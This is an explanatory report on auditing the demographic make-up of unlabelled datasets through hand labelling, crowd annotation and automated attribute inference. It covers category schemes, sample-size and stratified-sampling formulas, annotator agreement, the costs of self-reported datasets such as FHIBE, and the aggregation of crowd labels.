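# Measuring who is in a dataset that has no demographic labels: hand labelling, crowd annotation and automated inference

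## What a demographic audit measures and why the labels are missing

A demographic audit counts the people in a dataset by gender, race, skin tone, age or a similar characteristic, and reports the size of each group. For example, a researcher might have a million photographs that a program copied from public web pages and want to know what share of them show women. Each file has an image, a web address and perhaps a caption, but a caption like "our new office" doesn't indicate the gender of anyone pictured. Since nobody has recorded who is in the pictures, a person has to label them or a trained model has to guess.

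Scraped datasets usually lack demographic labels because they draw on thousands of websites, where people who post a photograph, a comment or a list of names rarely record anyone's race. Datasets that researchers use to test for bias are not much better. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of them. Most came from the web, directly or through an older scraped set, and only four mention the consent of the people shown. Companies that could ask their own customers often prefer not to. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) lists several reasons: European privacy law allows the collection of data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions of consent, legal departments advise caution, and a firm that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it risks lawsuits.

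Asking people for their demographics is possible but expensive. Xiang and colleagues recruited volunteers through data vendors, had them describe themselves, and paid them a median of twelve times the local minimum wage. They collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people. The researcher's collection of a million photographs is about a hundred times as large, and most of the people in it are strangers whom nobody could trace.

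The make-up of such a collection matters because models learn from it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined about two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", in a set of about 400 million captioned web images. For each word, it measured how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women. It then measured how strongly CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images, associate the same words with women or men. A linear fit from the data to the models accounted for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in gender bias. This is a strong correlation, but the study did not retrain a model on altered data to test whether the data causes the bias.

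### Share and disparity

In this report, the *collection* is the set of images, posts or records under study. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as gender or race, by which the audit groups people. A group's *share*, written p, is the fraction of the collection that belongs to it, and the *disparity* is one group's share minus the other's.

Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, give the example of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", with about 89 images of men and 11 of women. The disparity is the share of women minus the share of men, or 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78. It is negative because women are the smaller group, and its absolute value measures how lopsided the collection is, from 0 for an even split to 1 when only one group appears. If a collection contains only two groups and one has share p, the other has share 1 − p, so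 the disparity is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. An error of 0.03 in the share therefore becomes an error of 0.06 in the disparity.

Keswani and Celis date the CEO count to 2019, but it is probably older. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) gives the same 11 per cent figure and cites a 2015 University of Washington study, which compared it with the 27 per cent of US chief executives who were women. Search results can be compared with the actual workforce as well as with a disparity of zero. A workforce with 27 per cent women has a disparity of −0.46, so the search results were more skewed than the job itself.

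With more than two groups, Keswani and Celis suggest taking the difference between the largest and smallest shares. This single figure leaves out the groups in between, so for race a list of every group's share is usually more useful.

### What the labels are for

How many labels an audit needs, and how accurate they must be, depends on the question. If the researcher wants only one overall share, such as the share of women, labelling a modest random sample of the million photographs is enough. Individual mistakes are also tolerable up to a point, because a woman labelled as a man and a man labelled as a woman cancel out in the total.

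An audit needs many more labels when it has to produce shares for many sub-collections. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) measured the gender balance of Google's image results for 3,495 occupations and social roles, with 100 images for each. A random sample of 1,000 from those 349,500 images would have held, on average, less than a third of an image per category. The researchers hired 6,392 online workers to label the whole set. Their scale runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the opposite direction from the disparity above. Across the 2,986 categories that they could also compare with text, images leaned male by 0.14 on average, which corresponds to about 57 per cent men. The same labels showed that 62 per cent of those categories leaned male, which they could not have learned from an overall share. A later study by Guilbeault's group examined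 gender and age together, which requires both labels for the same person. According to a Springer Nature press release, *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, the study covered nearly 1.4 million images from five platforms and suggested that women appear younger than men across occupations and roles.

The most demanding aim is to label every person, so that the researcher can link groups to topics and ask, for instance, whose pictures have captions about crime. Girrbach and colleagues did this for people across LAION-400M. Labelling errors do much more harm here than in an overall count. If a labeller infers gender from a nurse's uniform, the researcher will find that nurses are women, even if the pictures show men.

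### Perceived and self-identified attributes

A *perceived attribute* is one that an observer or a model infers from a person's appearance, writing or name. A *self-identified attribute* is one that the person reports. The two often match, but the rate varies widely between groups. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews surveys that recorded both. In one large US health survey, observers agreed with 98 per cent of people who called themselves White and 96 per cent of those who called themselves Black, but with only 35 per cent of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In a Latin American project, 61 per cent of interviewers' classifications matched the respondent's own. An audit that relies on perceived attributes can therefore be badly wrong about a small group even when it is nearly right about the large ones.

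The race people report for themselves can also change over time and between settings. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of US census data in which 6.1 per cent of respondents, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. They also cite a survey in which 12 per cent of adolescents gave one race at home and another at school.

Lu and colleagues prefer self-report wherever possible for health research, but for photographs, perception is often the right thing to measure because viewers judge strangers by their appearance. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, argue that a page of male-looking chief executives does nothing to counter the stereotype, regardless of how those executives identify. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, say that self-reports suit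 studies of how a system treats its users' identities, while outside labels suit studies of how it handles people who look a certain way.

The labelling method limits which kind of attribute an audit can measure. People who label photographs, whether researchers or paid workers, can report only what they perceive. A model trained on their labels imitates their perceptions, while one trained on people's self-descriptions guesses at self-description from whatever correlates with it, and the guess may be poor for any one person. Knowing how someone identifies requires asking them or finding a record in which they have already answered. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) took the race and gender of 5,103 Brazilian politicians from official election records. They warn that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what a candidate declares. Such records also cover few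 of the people in a scraped collection, because most have never run for office.

### Categories

A demographic audit needs a list of categories before labelling starts, and that list partly determines the result. For gender, there are usually two categories. CelebA, a widely used set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, has a binary gender label assigned from appearance, and according to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), its documentation contains little about who did the labelling or how they handled unclear cases. Guilbeault and colleagues offered their workers a "non-binary" option but left those judgements, 2 per cent of the total, out of the analysis. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that the documentation of face datasets hardly ever explains how the makers arrived at their gender and race categories.

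Race schemes differ far more. Lu and colleagues listed the US census groups in 2022 as White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, with Hispanic as a separate ethnicity that could go with any of them. *FairFace* (2019), a widely used set of face photographs, started from a US classification and ended with seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle East and Latino. It made Latino a race, and it dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because its makers found too few pictures of them. DiveFace, which *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) describes, has three groups, one of which puts sub-Saharan Africa together with India and Bangladesh. So a woman from Chennai is Asian in the US census, Indian in FairFace, and in the same group as a woman from Lagos in DiveFace. Classifiers reach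 up to 98 per cent accuracy on the three DiveFace groups, but high accuracy is no evidence that the categories are sensible. No US scheme includes *parda*, the census category that 45.3 per cent of Brazilians chose in 2022. Diano and colleagues leave the word untranslated because "mixed-race" implies a claim about ancestry that the Brazilian term does not make.

Category names can be the same in two datasets but applied differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested for this in four face datasets that all have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). They trained one classifier on each dataset, assuming that it would learn to label faces as the dataset's annotators had, and then had all four classify the same pictures. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90 per cent of the labels in its own dataset but only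 64 per cent of those in FairFace. The other three lost about 5 to 13 per cent of their accuracy, on average, when tested on other datasets.

A classifier might fail on unfamiliar faces because datasets define race differently or because it has seen too few examples. To test this, Khan and Fu split each of four datasets into thirds, trained a classifier on each third, and measured how well classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another. For three of the datasets, they agreed more than classifiers trained on different full datasets did, although each had seen only a third of the data. LAOFIW was the exception. On balance, the result suggests that the datasets follow different rules for assigning race, and that the failures are not merely due to a lack of examples.

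Agreement also varies by group. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers. Both express how often labellers agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Averaged over the datasets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu then collected pictures of eight ethnic groups. Agreement was almost complete on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and much weaker on Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the spread is very wide. Khan and Fu read this as a sign that the datasets encode stereotypes, so that people who fit a category's stereotype get a consistent label and other people's labels depend on who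 labelled the dataset. Two audits of the same million photographs, one using a classifier trained on BFW and the other a classifier trained on FairFace, could therefore report different racial make-ups without either being wrong by its own standard.

Human raters have similar trouble. In a small study in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), people guessed the race of computer-generated faces without seeing the instructions that produced them. Their guesses were reliable for Asian, Black and White faces but not for the remaining categories, which the study then merged into "Others".

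Some audits record skin tone instead of race. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types. Schumann and colleagues point out that dermatologists developed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet treatment, not to describe appearance. The dermatologists started with four types and added the two darkest later. Critics find the scale still skewed towards light skin. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones. It is meant to cover a broader range while keeping the tones few enough for labellers to tell neighbouring ones apart.

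The usual objection to labelling skin tone is that lighting changes how it looks in a photograph. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), an annotated set of 16,256 images, includes two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin tone looks visibly different, and uses them to argue for labelling ethnicity instead. This is a strong objection to measuring colour from pixels, but a weaker one to using trained raters, who seem able to allow for the light. Schumann and colleagues had workers in five countries rate photographs of 19 people on the Monk scale, and the typical distance from Monk's own rating was 0.78 of a step in both good and bad light. The median rating was within one step of Monk's for all but one person. Ratings do vary with where the raters live, however. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to put one subject at tones 3 to 5, and those in the United States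 at 5 to 7. A difference of that size can move a person from one group to the other if the audit later combines the ten tones into "light" and "dark".

Merging categories also changes how many images get a label. Celis and Keswani collected the top 100 Google images for 96 occupations in December 2019 and had three workers rate each on the Fitzpatrick scale. Only about 40 per cent of the images received a majority for one of the six types. Merging the six types into fair and dark raised the labelled share to 62 per cent, presumably because many disagreements had been between neighbouring types.

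The measured disparity also depends on whether the audit counts images labelled "unclear". In the same collection, workers labelled 35 per cent of images male and 26 per cent female; the rest had no single main person, were cartoons, or left the workers unable to tell. Women therefore make up 26 per cent of all images, or 43 per cent of the images with a gender label. Both figures are correct, and the disparity is −0.09 on the first basis and −0.15 on the second. The shortcut 2p − 1 fails on the first basis. With p = 0.26 it gives −0.48, because it counts every unclear image as a man. The difference between the two bases can be even larger for race. In LAION-400M, about 28 per cent of detected people received the label White and more than half received "unclear", so the White share is 28 per cent of all detected people or well over half of those with a race label. Dropping the unclear cases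 is safe only if they resemble the others, and there is good reason to doubt that when labellers hesitate over some groups more than others.

### Faces, people or images

Auditors also need to choose the unit of counting carefully, because it can change the result. A dataset might contain three photographs: a woman alone, a man alone, and one woman in a meeting with four men. Women are two of the seven people, or 29 per cent, but they appear in two of the three images, or 67 per cent. If the audit counts only the main person in each picture, as Celis and Keswani did, the result depends on who stands at the front of the meeting. Counting faces would miss anyone with their back to the camera.

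In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues counted almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images. Men made up 42 per cent of the people and women 35 per cent, but the gap between images showing only men and images showing only women was narrower, and 17 per cent of images showed both. The results can also depend on whether an audit counts images or individuals. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their analysis on 511,946 pictures of 72,214 celebrities, about seven each, and in such a collection a famous actor can count once as an individual or several hundred times in images. The number of images is probably the better measure for training, since a model is trained on every image, but the number of individuals may be better for a claim about who gets represented.

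### Three routes to a label

The simplest method is to label by hand. The researcher draws a random part of the collection, the *labelled sample*, decides with a colleague or two which demographic categories the people in each picture belong to, and uses each category's share of the sample as an estimate for the whole collection. The people who defined the categories also apply them, which avoids many misunderstandings, and because the sample is random, the researcher can calculate a margin of error. But the labels reflect the perception of only a few people, and each new collection needs a new labelled sample.

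In crowd annotation, paid workers on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk label the images. Several workers usually label each picture, and the majority label is used. This is how Guilbeault and colleagues could label hundreds of thousands of images. The method saves researchers time but costs money. It also adds a wider range of views if the workers come from varied backgrounds; otherwise, it mostly repeats one perspective.

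Automated inference uses an *attribute classifier*, a trained model that assigns a protected attribute to a person in an image, a name or a text. It is the only one of the three methods that can cheaply label everyone in a very large collection. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that it is extremely common in practice because it is immediately feasible, and that it carries the greatest risk of inaccuracy when used alone. It can also make more mistakes about one group than another, and a larger collection does not correct that imbalance. To avoid the expense of labelling every new collection, Keswani and Celis use a variant that compares unlabelled items with a small *control set* of labelled examples.

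Researchers sometimes advertise their methods as needing no labels. The collection itself needs none, but the methods still depend on human judgment. Celis and Keswani devised a way to pick a more diverse set of search results without labelling any of the images searched. But people still had to supply the reference pictures that guide the selection, either by choosing them by eye for a mix of gender and skin tone or by drawing them from a labelled dataset, and paid workers were needed to establish that the results were more diverse. Girrbach and colleagues went further and trained their classifiers on labels from other models, but still had two people label 648 images by hand to provide an independent check on the rest. Auditors need human labels either to produce an estimate from a sample or to measure how often a classifier is wrong.

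## Labelling a random sample by hand

Two random samples from the same million photographs would give slightly different shares of women, so the researcher first chooses a margin of error, e, and then works out how many labels, n, will keep the estimate within it:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The formula comes from treating each label as 1 for a woman and 0 for anyone else. These labels have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the true share of women, and the average of n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of random samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin of error e and solving for n gives the formula.

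Since p is not known in advance, the safe assumption is p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. For a margin of ±5 percentage points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384.2, which rounds up to 385 labels. A margin of ±3 points takes 1,068. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The margin for a two-group disparity is twice as wide, so 385 labels give a margin of ±0.10, and ±0.05 takes 1,537.

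The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, and for large collections it hardly matters. Each random draw has the same chance, p, of showing a woman whether the collection holds one million pictures or ten million, so the count of women in 385 draws varies by the same amount. Size matters only when the sample covers a noticeable part of the collection, because the only uncertainty is about the pictures left unlabelled. Statistics Canada's manual *Survey Methods and Practices* corrects for this by multiplying n by N/(N + n), where N is the number of items. The sample stays at 385 labels for a million photographs, but falls to 371 for 10,000, 278 for 1,000 and 80 for 100.

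Xiang and colleagues used a sample of this kind to look for fraud in FHIBE, a set of volunteers' photographs that Sony AI released in 2025. They suspected that some participants had submitted other people's pictures from the web. After a first round of exclusions, they drew 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random and searched online for each one by hand. They found 14, or 3.5 per cent, and reported a margin of error of ±1.7 points. The formula gives ±1.8, or ±1.6 after correcting for the small population.

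Some audits need a larger sample than the formula gives. In the occupation images that Celis and Keswani collected, workers could label only 61 per cent as male or female, so 385 usable labels would have required about 632 images. People in the same photograph also tend to resemble each other, so a picture of a women's football team adds eleven labels but not much more information than one label would. Survey statisticians multiply n by a "design effect" to allow for such clusters. When nobody has measured the design effect, Statistics Canada suggests using at least 2, which would raise the sample from 385 people to 770, and warns that it can reach 6 or 7.

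### Rare and intersecting groups

A margin of ±5 points is useless for a group that makes up 1.71 per cent of a collection. With p = 0.0171 and e = 0.05, the formula gives 26 labels, and a sample that small would probably include no members of the group. Statistics Canada advises choosing the margin to suit the smallest share that matters, for example ±1 or ±2 points for a share of 5 per cent. Estimating the 1.71 per cent share to within ±0.5 points takes about 2,583 labels, which would include about 44 members of the group. A sample of 385 would include six or seven on average. If it included none, the group's share could still be as high as 0.8 per cent.

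Groups that combine two attributes are often this small. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports labels for 15,762 images from COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. Only 226 of them, or 1.4 per cent, showed darker-skinned women. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 14 of those images, which is enough to show that the group is rare but far too few to study how the pictures portray its members.

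Stratified sampling finds more members of a rare group with the same number of labels. The researcher divides the collection into parts, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights the group's share of each stratum by the stratum's size. Suppose the researcher has a million photographs and can afford to label 2,000. In 50,000 of the million, the captions contain words that hint at the rare group. The group makes up 20 per cent of those 50,000 and 0.4 per cent of the other 950,000, so its overall share is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.004 = 0.0138, or 1.38 per cent.

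| Division of the 2,000 labels | Group members in the sample, on average | Margin of error for the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 28 | ±0.51 points |
| 1,000 from each stratum | 204 | ±0.39 points |
| 500 from the small stratum, 1,500 from the large one | 106 | ±0.35 points |

An even split gives the most group members to examine, but the allocation in the last row is better for estimating the overall share. It uses Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The large stratum gets more labels because errors there have a larger effect on the overall estimate. In the even split, each group member from the large stratum stands for 950 photographs, and each one from the small stratum for only 50. Leaving out these weights would be a serious error, because 204 members in 2,000 labels would then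 give a share of about 10 per cent.

The strata can be rough. If a caption word often misleads, the sample becomes less efficient but the estimate stays unbiased, because people still label every picture in the sample and every picture had a known chance of selection. For collections without captions or other clues, Statistics Canada's *Sample design* describes two-phase sampling. The researcher draws a large first sample, records information that is quick and inexpensive to collect, and uses it to form strata for a smaller second sample, which people label carefully.

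### How to label carefully

The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the full dataset. If labellers count everyone with long hair as a woman, a sample of 10,000 will be as biased as a sample of 385, but its narrower margin will make the result look more reliable. Careful teams therefore write guidelines before they start, defining the categories, the unit of counting, and how to handle drawings, children and people seen from behind. The guidelines should include examples from the collection, since *Skin Deep* (2023) found that skin-tone labels are sensitive to the type of image. A practice round on a few dozen items usually reveals cases that the first draft of the guidelines missed.

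Labellers should also get only the information they need. For the second version of Casual Conversations, a video dataset from Meta, raters judged the pitch of each speaker's voice from the audio alone. Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* that this was meant to stop a speaker's apparent gender on screen from influencing the raters. The same reasoning supports hiding the captions in an audit of gender and occupation, because a labeller who reads "nurse" before looking at a blurred figure is already leaning towards an answer.

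At least two people should label some of the items independently, and they need a way to say that they can't tell. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), an audit of computer-generated faces, annotators could mark that an image had no visual cues to gender, skin colour or age. The audit could then report how often each image generator produced these images, which would have been impossible if annotators had been forced to guess. Another option is to let labellers give an answer but mark it as uncertain. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) had eight raters judge the skin type of each person in the first Casual Conversations dataset. An uncertain vote counted as half, and the type with the highest total was chosen. Four confident votes for type III would therefore beat four votes for type IV if two of the type IV votes were uncertain.

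When labellers disagree, they can discuss the item or pass it to someone else for a final decision. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin types for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of legislators' photographs. Some disagreements suggest that the categories are too fine. The three annotators for *Fairness is in the details* (2025) merged Fitzpatrick types III and IV because they could hardly tell them apart. The team should keep the original labels and calculate agreement from those, because discussion removes the disagreements.

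The percentage of items on which two labellers agree can be misleading when a group is rare. If each labeller marks 5 per cent of the pictures as women, with no overlap, they agree on 90 per cent of the pictures but never agree that a picture shows a woman. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the chance agreement, calculated from how often each labeller uses each category. In this example c is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If each labeller had marked half the pictures as women, c would be 0.5, and the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

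Agreement also depends on the attribute, so a single figure for a whole project can hide low agreement on one of them. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), where several workers labelled each person, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for gender but only 0.24 for six skin types. Merging the types into lighter and darker raised it to 0.59. A team that can collect extra labels should probably collect them for skin tone before gender.

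*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) is an audit of how image generators portray people who are not cisgender. Six annotators from the researchers' own institutions labelled 984 images, mostly in separate batches of about 150. Two of them also labelled a shared batch of 100. Their agreement on that batch averaged 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that uses the same scale. It ranged from 0.56 for whether the image contained a flag to 1.00 for whether it contained a person.

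When time is limited, it makes sense to label most items once and a shared batch twice. Labelling 1,155 images once takes as much work as labelling 385 images three times, and would narrow the margin of error from ±5 to ±2.9 percentage points. Relying on single labels is only safe when agreement on the shared batch is high, because otherwise the result for any image depends too much on who labelled it.

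The choice of labellers for *Stereotypes and Smut* is easier to criticise. All six lived in Europe, and the researchers selected them partly for their interest in making AI more inclusive. High agreement among such similar people doesn't show that others would see the same things. The problem is worse when authors label their own data, as they did for *MIBE* (2026), a benchmark for image generators that records the demographic attributes of its reference subjects "as depicted". Authors know the guidelines best, but they also expect a particular result, which could bias their labels. Having an outsider label part of the sample is an easy way to check for this.

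Separate teams can label the same items differently even when they have the same instructions. Xiang and colleagues had each of their data vendors label the same 70 images three times, with different annotators each time. For attributes, agreement was above 80 per cent within a vendor but only 70 per cent between vendors. An audit that splits its work between two offices should therefore have both label some of the same items.

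### Where hand labelling becomes expensive

A random sample saves little work when an audit must estimate a group's share separately in each of many sub-collections. Guilbeault and colleagues had 100 images in each of 3,495 categories, or 349,500 in all. For a margin of ±5 points in every category, they would have needed to label 80 images per category, or 279,600 in all. A margin of ±10 points would still have required 49 per category, or 171,255 in all.

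Collections that keep changing need repeated labelling. A sample of search results describes them only on the day it was drawn, so next month's audit needs new labels. Measuring the change between two dates is harder, because both estimates have errors. If the samples are independent and each estimate has a margin of ±5 points, the difference has a margin of about ±7. Measuring a change to within ±3 points takes about 2,135 labels on each date. Statistics Canada recommends replacing only part of the sample each time, which makes estimates of change more precise. For an archive that only grows, the old labels remain valid, and the researcher can treat the new files as another stratum.

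Sampling doesn't help when the researcher needs a label for every person. At ten seconds a label, labelling each of the almost 200 million people in LAION-400M once would take about 556,000 hours, or roughly 280 years of full-time work. Hiring a crowd makes each label cheaper and shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Asking people about themselves

People's own answers are the most faithful source for how they identify, but for photographs they are also by far the most expensive to collect. The two Casual Conversations datasets and FHIBE are the main examples. All three were built to test whether AI systems work equally well for different groups, so their makers were willing to pay for the answers.

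For the first Casual Conversations dataset, Hazirbas and colleagues filmed 3,011 paid actors in five US cities, making about fifteen one-minute videos of each. The actors stated their own age and gender. They could give their gender as male, female or other, or decline to answer, and 0.1 per cent chose "other". Porgali and colleagues extended the project to 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States. These participants could also give their language, disabilities and physical features. Every question was optional, and participants could withdraw their data later. Both datasets record perceived rather than self-reported skin tone, and neither labels race.

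*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that Sony AI considered ten data vendors, tried out six and selected four, which recruited participants from their pools of online workers. Participants had to be adults and answer two out of three English questions correctly. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage and state the pay range in advance.

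Participants submitted up to ten photographs of themselves and described what the pictures showed. They gave their pronouns instead of their gender, which the researchers considered more sensitive, and their ancestry instead of their race. For ancestry, Xiang and colleagues required a broad region such as Africa or Asia, left the sub-region optional, and allowed more than one choice. Participants also reported their own skin tone, unlike those in Casual Conversations. They could answer "prefer not to say" to several questions, including the one about pronouns. Anyone who later withdraws consent keeps the payment.

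Costs of this kind are rarely public. Of the 27 other datasets that Xiang and colleagues examined, only the Chicago Face Database had published any, including the $20 it paid each participant. Sony AI spent about $308,500 on 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, plus about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The team then rejected almost two-thirds of the images, many for poor quality or faulty consent forms, so each of the 10,318 images it kept cost about $30 to collect. At that rate, a million photographs would cost $30 million. Adding the $450,000 brings the cost of the images Sony AI kept to about $74 each, or $383 a person, before the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project at least part-time.

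Self-reports can also be false. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that FHIBE accepts people's answers about age and pronouns because nobody can verify them. Vendors generally paid more for people from hard-to-recruit groups, which gave others a reason to pretend to belong to them. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. If the 3.5 per cent rate from its random check also holds for the 1,617 people it didn't check, more than fifty of them had pictures online that the earlier searches had missed. Some may have posted those pictures themselves rather than committed fraud, but the estimate is still a reason not to treat self-reported labels as perfect.

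Checking a classifier before applying it to a scraped collection is one of the tasks for which an auditor would most want these datasets. Hazirbas and colleagues tested age and gender classifiers on theirs. But FHIBE, the most detailed public set of self-reported labels, is unavailable for this task because its terms of use forbid predicting its subjects' gender, race or ethnicity, and evaluating tools that sort people into such categories.

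Asking people costs much less when they already have the data and only need to hand it over. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They paid $2 for a survey, $5 for a user's conversations and up to $5 for other files. The total, excluding Prolific's fees, was at most $3,600 for about 138,000 conversations from people of known age and gender. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on a larger collection of the same kind, made up of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants in both studies were willing to sell their chat histories, and their demographics may differ a good deal from those of ChatGPT users in general.

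Researchers can rarely ask the people in a scraped collection to describe themselves. A sample needs only 385 people, but most files don't name the person shown, and whoever posted a photograph may not be in it. Using face recognition to find them would mean processing the biometric data of people who never agreed to it. Public figures would be heavily overrepresented among the few people a researcher could trace. Suppose 40 out of 385 people reply, and 20 of them are women. The share of women in the sample could be anything from 5 to 95 per cent, depending on the 345 who didn't reply. A larger sample with the same response rate would leave that range just as wide.

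Even if everyone replied, their answers would come years after the photographs were taken. Hazirbas and colleagues recorded gender as it was at the time of filming. Because most of the attributes can change, Xiang and colleagues had participants describe themselves separately for each photograph, except for their ancestry. A person traced ten years after someone copied their picture from the web can say how they identify now, and perhaps how they remember identifying then.

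## Buying labels from a crowd

A microtask platform is a website where clients post large numbers of small jobs and strangers do them for pay. To have photographs labelled, the researcher uploads them and writes a short task consisting of a picture with a box around one person, the question "What gender does this person appear to be?", and buttons for "woman", "man" and "can't tell". The platform shows each picture to several workers, collects their answers and passes on their pay. The researcher never meets the workers, so much of the effort goes into finding out who answers carefully and combining several answers into one label.

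### From several answers to one label

Platforms keep a record of each worker's past jobs, which researchers use as a first filter. For *Skin Deep*, an experiment on how people label skin tone, workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95 per cent. PHASE, the annotation project described in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, was open only to workers with "Masters" status, which Amazon gave to those with a good record. Approval rates are a rough guide because clients can reject good work. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker's account, lists mass rejections of completed tasks among the problems workers faced.

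A qualification test is more informative because it tests workers on the task itself. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, bought labels on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale from two companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs. Centaur's workers had to match the reference labels on at least 40 per cent of 25 images before their answers counted, and then had to stay above 40 per cent on their 50 most recent images. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because dermatologists matched each other exactly on only about half the images, and someone picking types at random would pass the first test about once in 200 attempts.

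Always choosing the most common label takes less effort and works better. Dermatologists classified about 30 per cent of this study's textbook images as type II. If the test images had the same mix, a worker who always clicked "type II" would pass the first test almost one time in five. Test images should therefore cover the categories evenly, especially in a gender audit, where always answering "man" could be right most of the time.

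Check questions are images with known labels, mixed in with the rest so that workers can't spot them. They identify workers who pass the test and then stop paying attention. The researcher pays for these answers too, so if one image in ten is a check question, each new label costs 11 per cent more.

The usual way to combine the answers is a majority vote among three workers. If each worker labels 90 per cent of pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). But voting is less accurate than asking one worker when most workers would make the same mistake. If only 40 per cent of workers would recognise a short-haired woman in a picture as a woman, the majority labels her correctly just 35 per cent of the time.

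Centaur Labs used a more flexible rule. It collected answers until one category led every other by three answers. If none did after 20 answers, it took the most common one. Easy images need few answers under this rule, so most of the money goes on the difficult ones.

A majority vote also gives careful and careless workers the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates each worker's reliability from the answers themselves:

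1. Take the majority answer for each picture as a provisional label.
2. For each worker, calculate how often they answered "woman" when the provisional label was "woman", and how often when it was "man". Also calculate the overall share of women.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each picture shows a woman.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

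Suppose that half the pictures show women and half show men, and that Ana labels 95 per cent of people correctly while Ben and Carl each label 60 per cent correctly. Ana labels a picture "woman" and the other two label it "man". The probability that a picture shows a woman and gets these labels is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.076. The probability that it shows a man and gets these labels is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.009. Given the labels, the probability that the picture shows a woman is therefore 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.009), or 89 per cent, although the majority answered "man".

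The model keeps separate error rates for women and men, which helps when a worker makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a worker labels half of all women as men but almost never labels a man as a woman, a "woman" label from that worker is much stronger evidence than a "man" label.

The model has no outside source of truth, so it can't correct mistakes that most workers share. If most workers assume that anyone in a nurse's uniform is a woman, a worker who looks at the face will often disagree with them and get a low weight. The model also needs many answers from each worker to estimate their error rates. Known labels help with the shared mistakes. Groh and colleagues, for example, weighted each worker by agreement with expert labels when they measured how strongly Centaur's workers agreed on an image.

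### The price of a label

The cost of a crowd project is:

cost = items × judgements per item × (seconds per judgement / 3,600) × hourly wage × (1 + platform fee)

With three judgements per picture, ten seconds per judgement and a wage of $15 an hour, each picture costs 3 × (10 / 3,600) × $15, or $0.125 before fees. A platform fee of one third would raise this to about $0.167.

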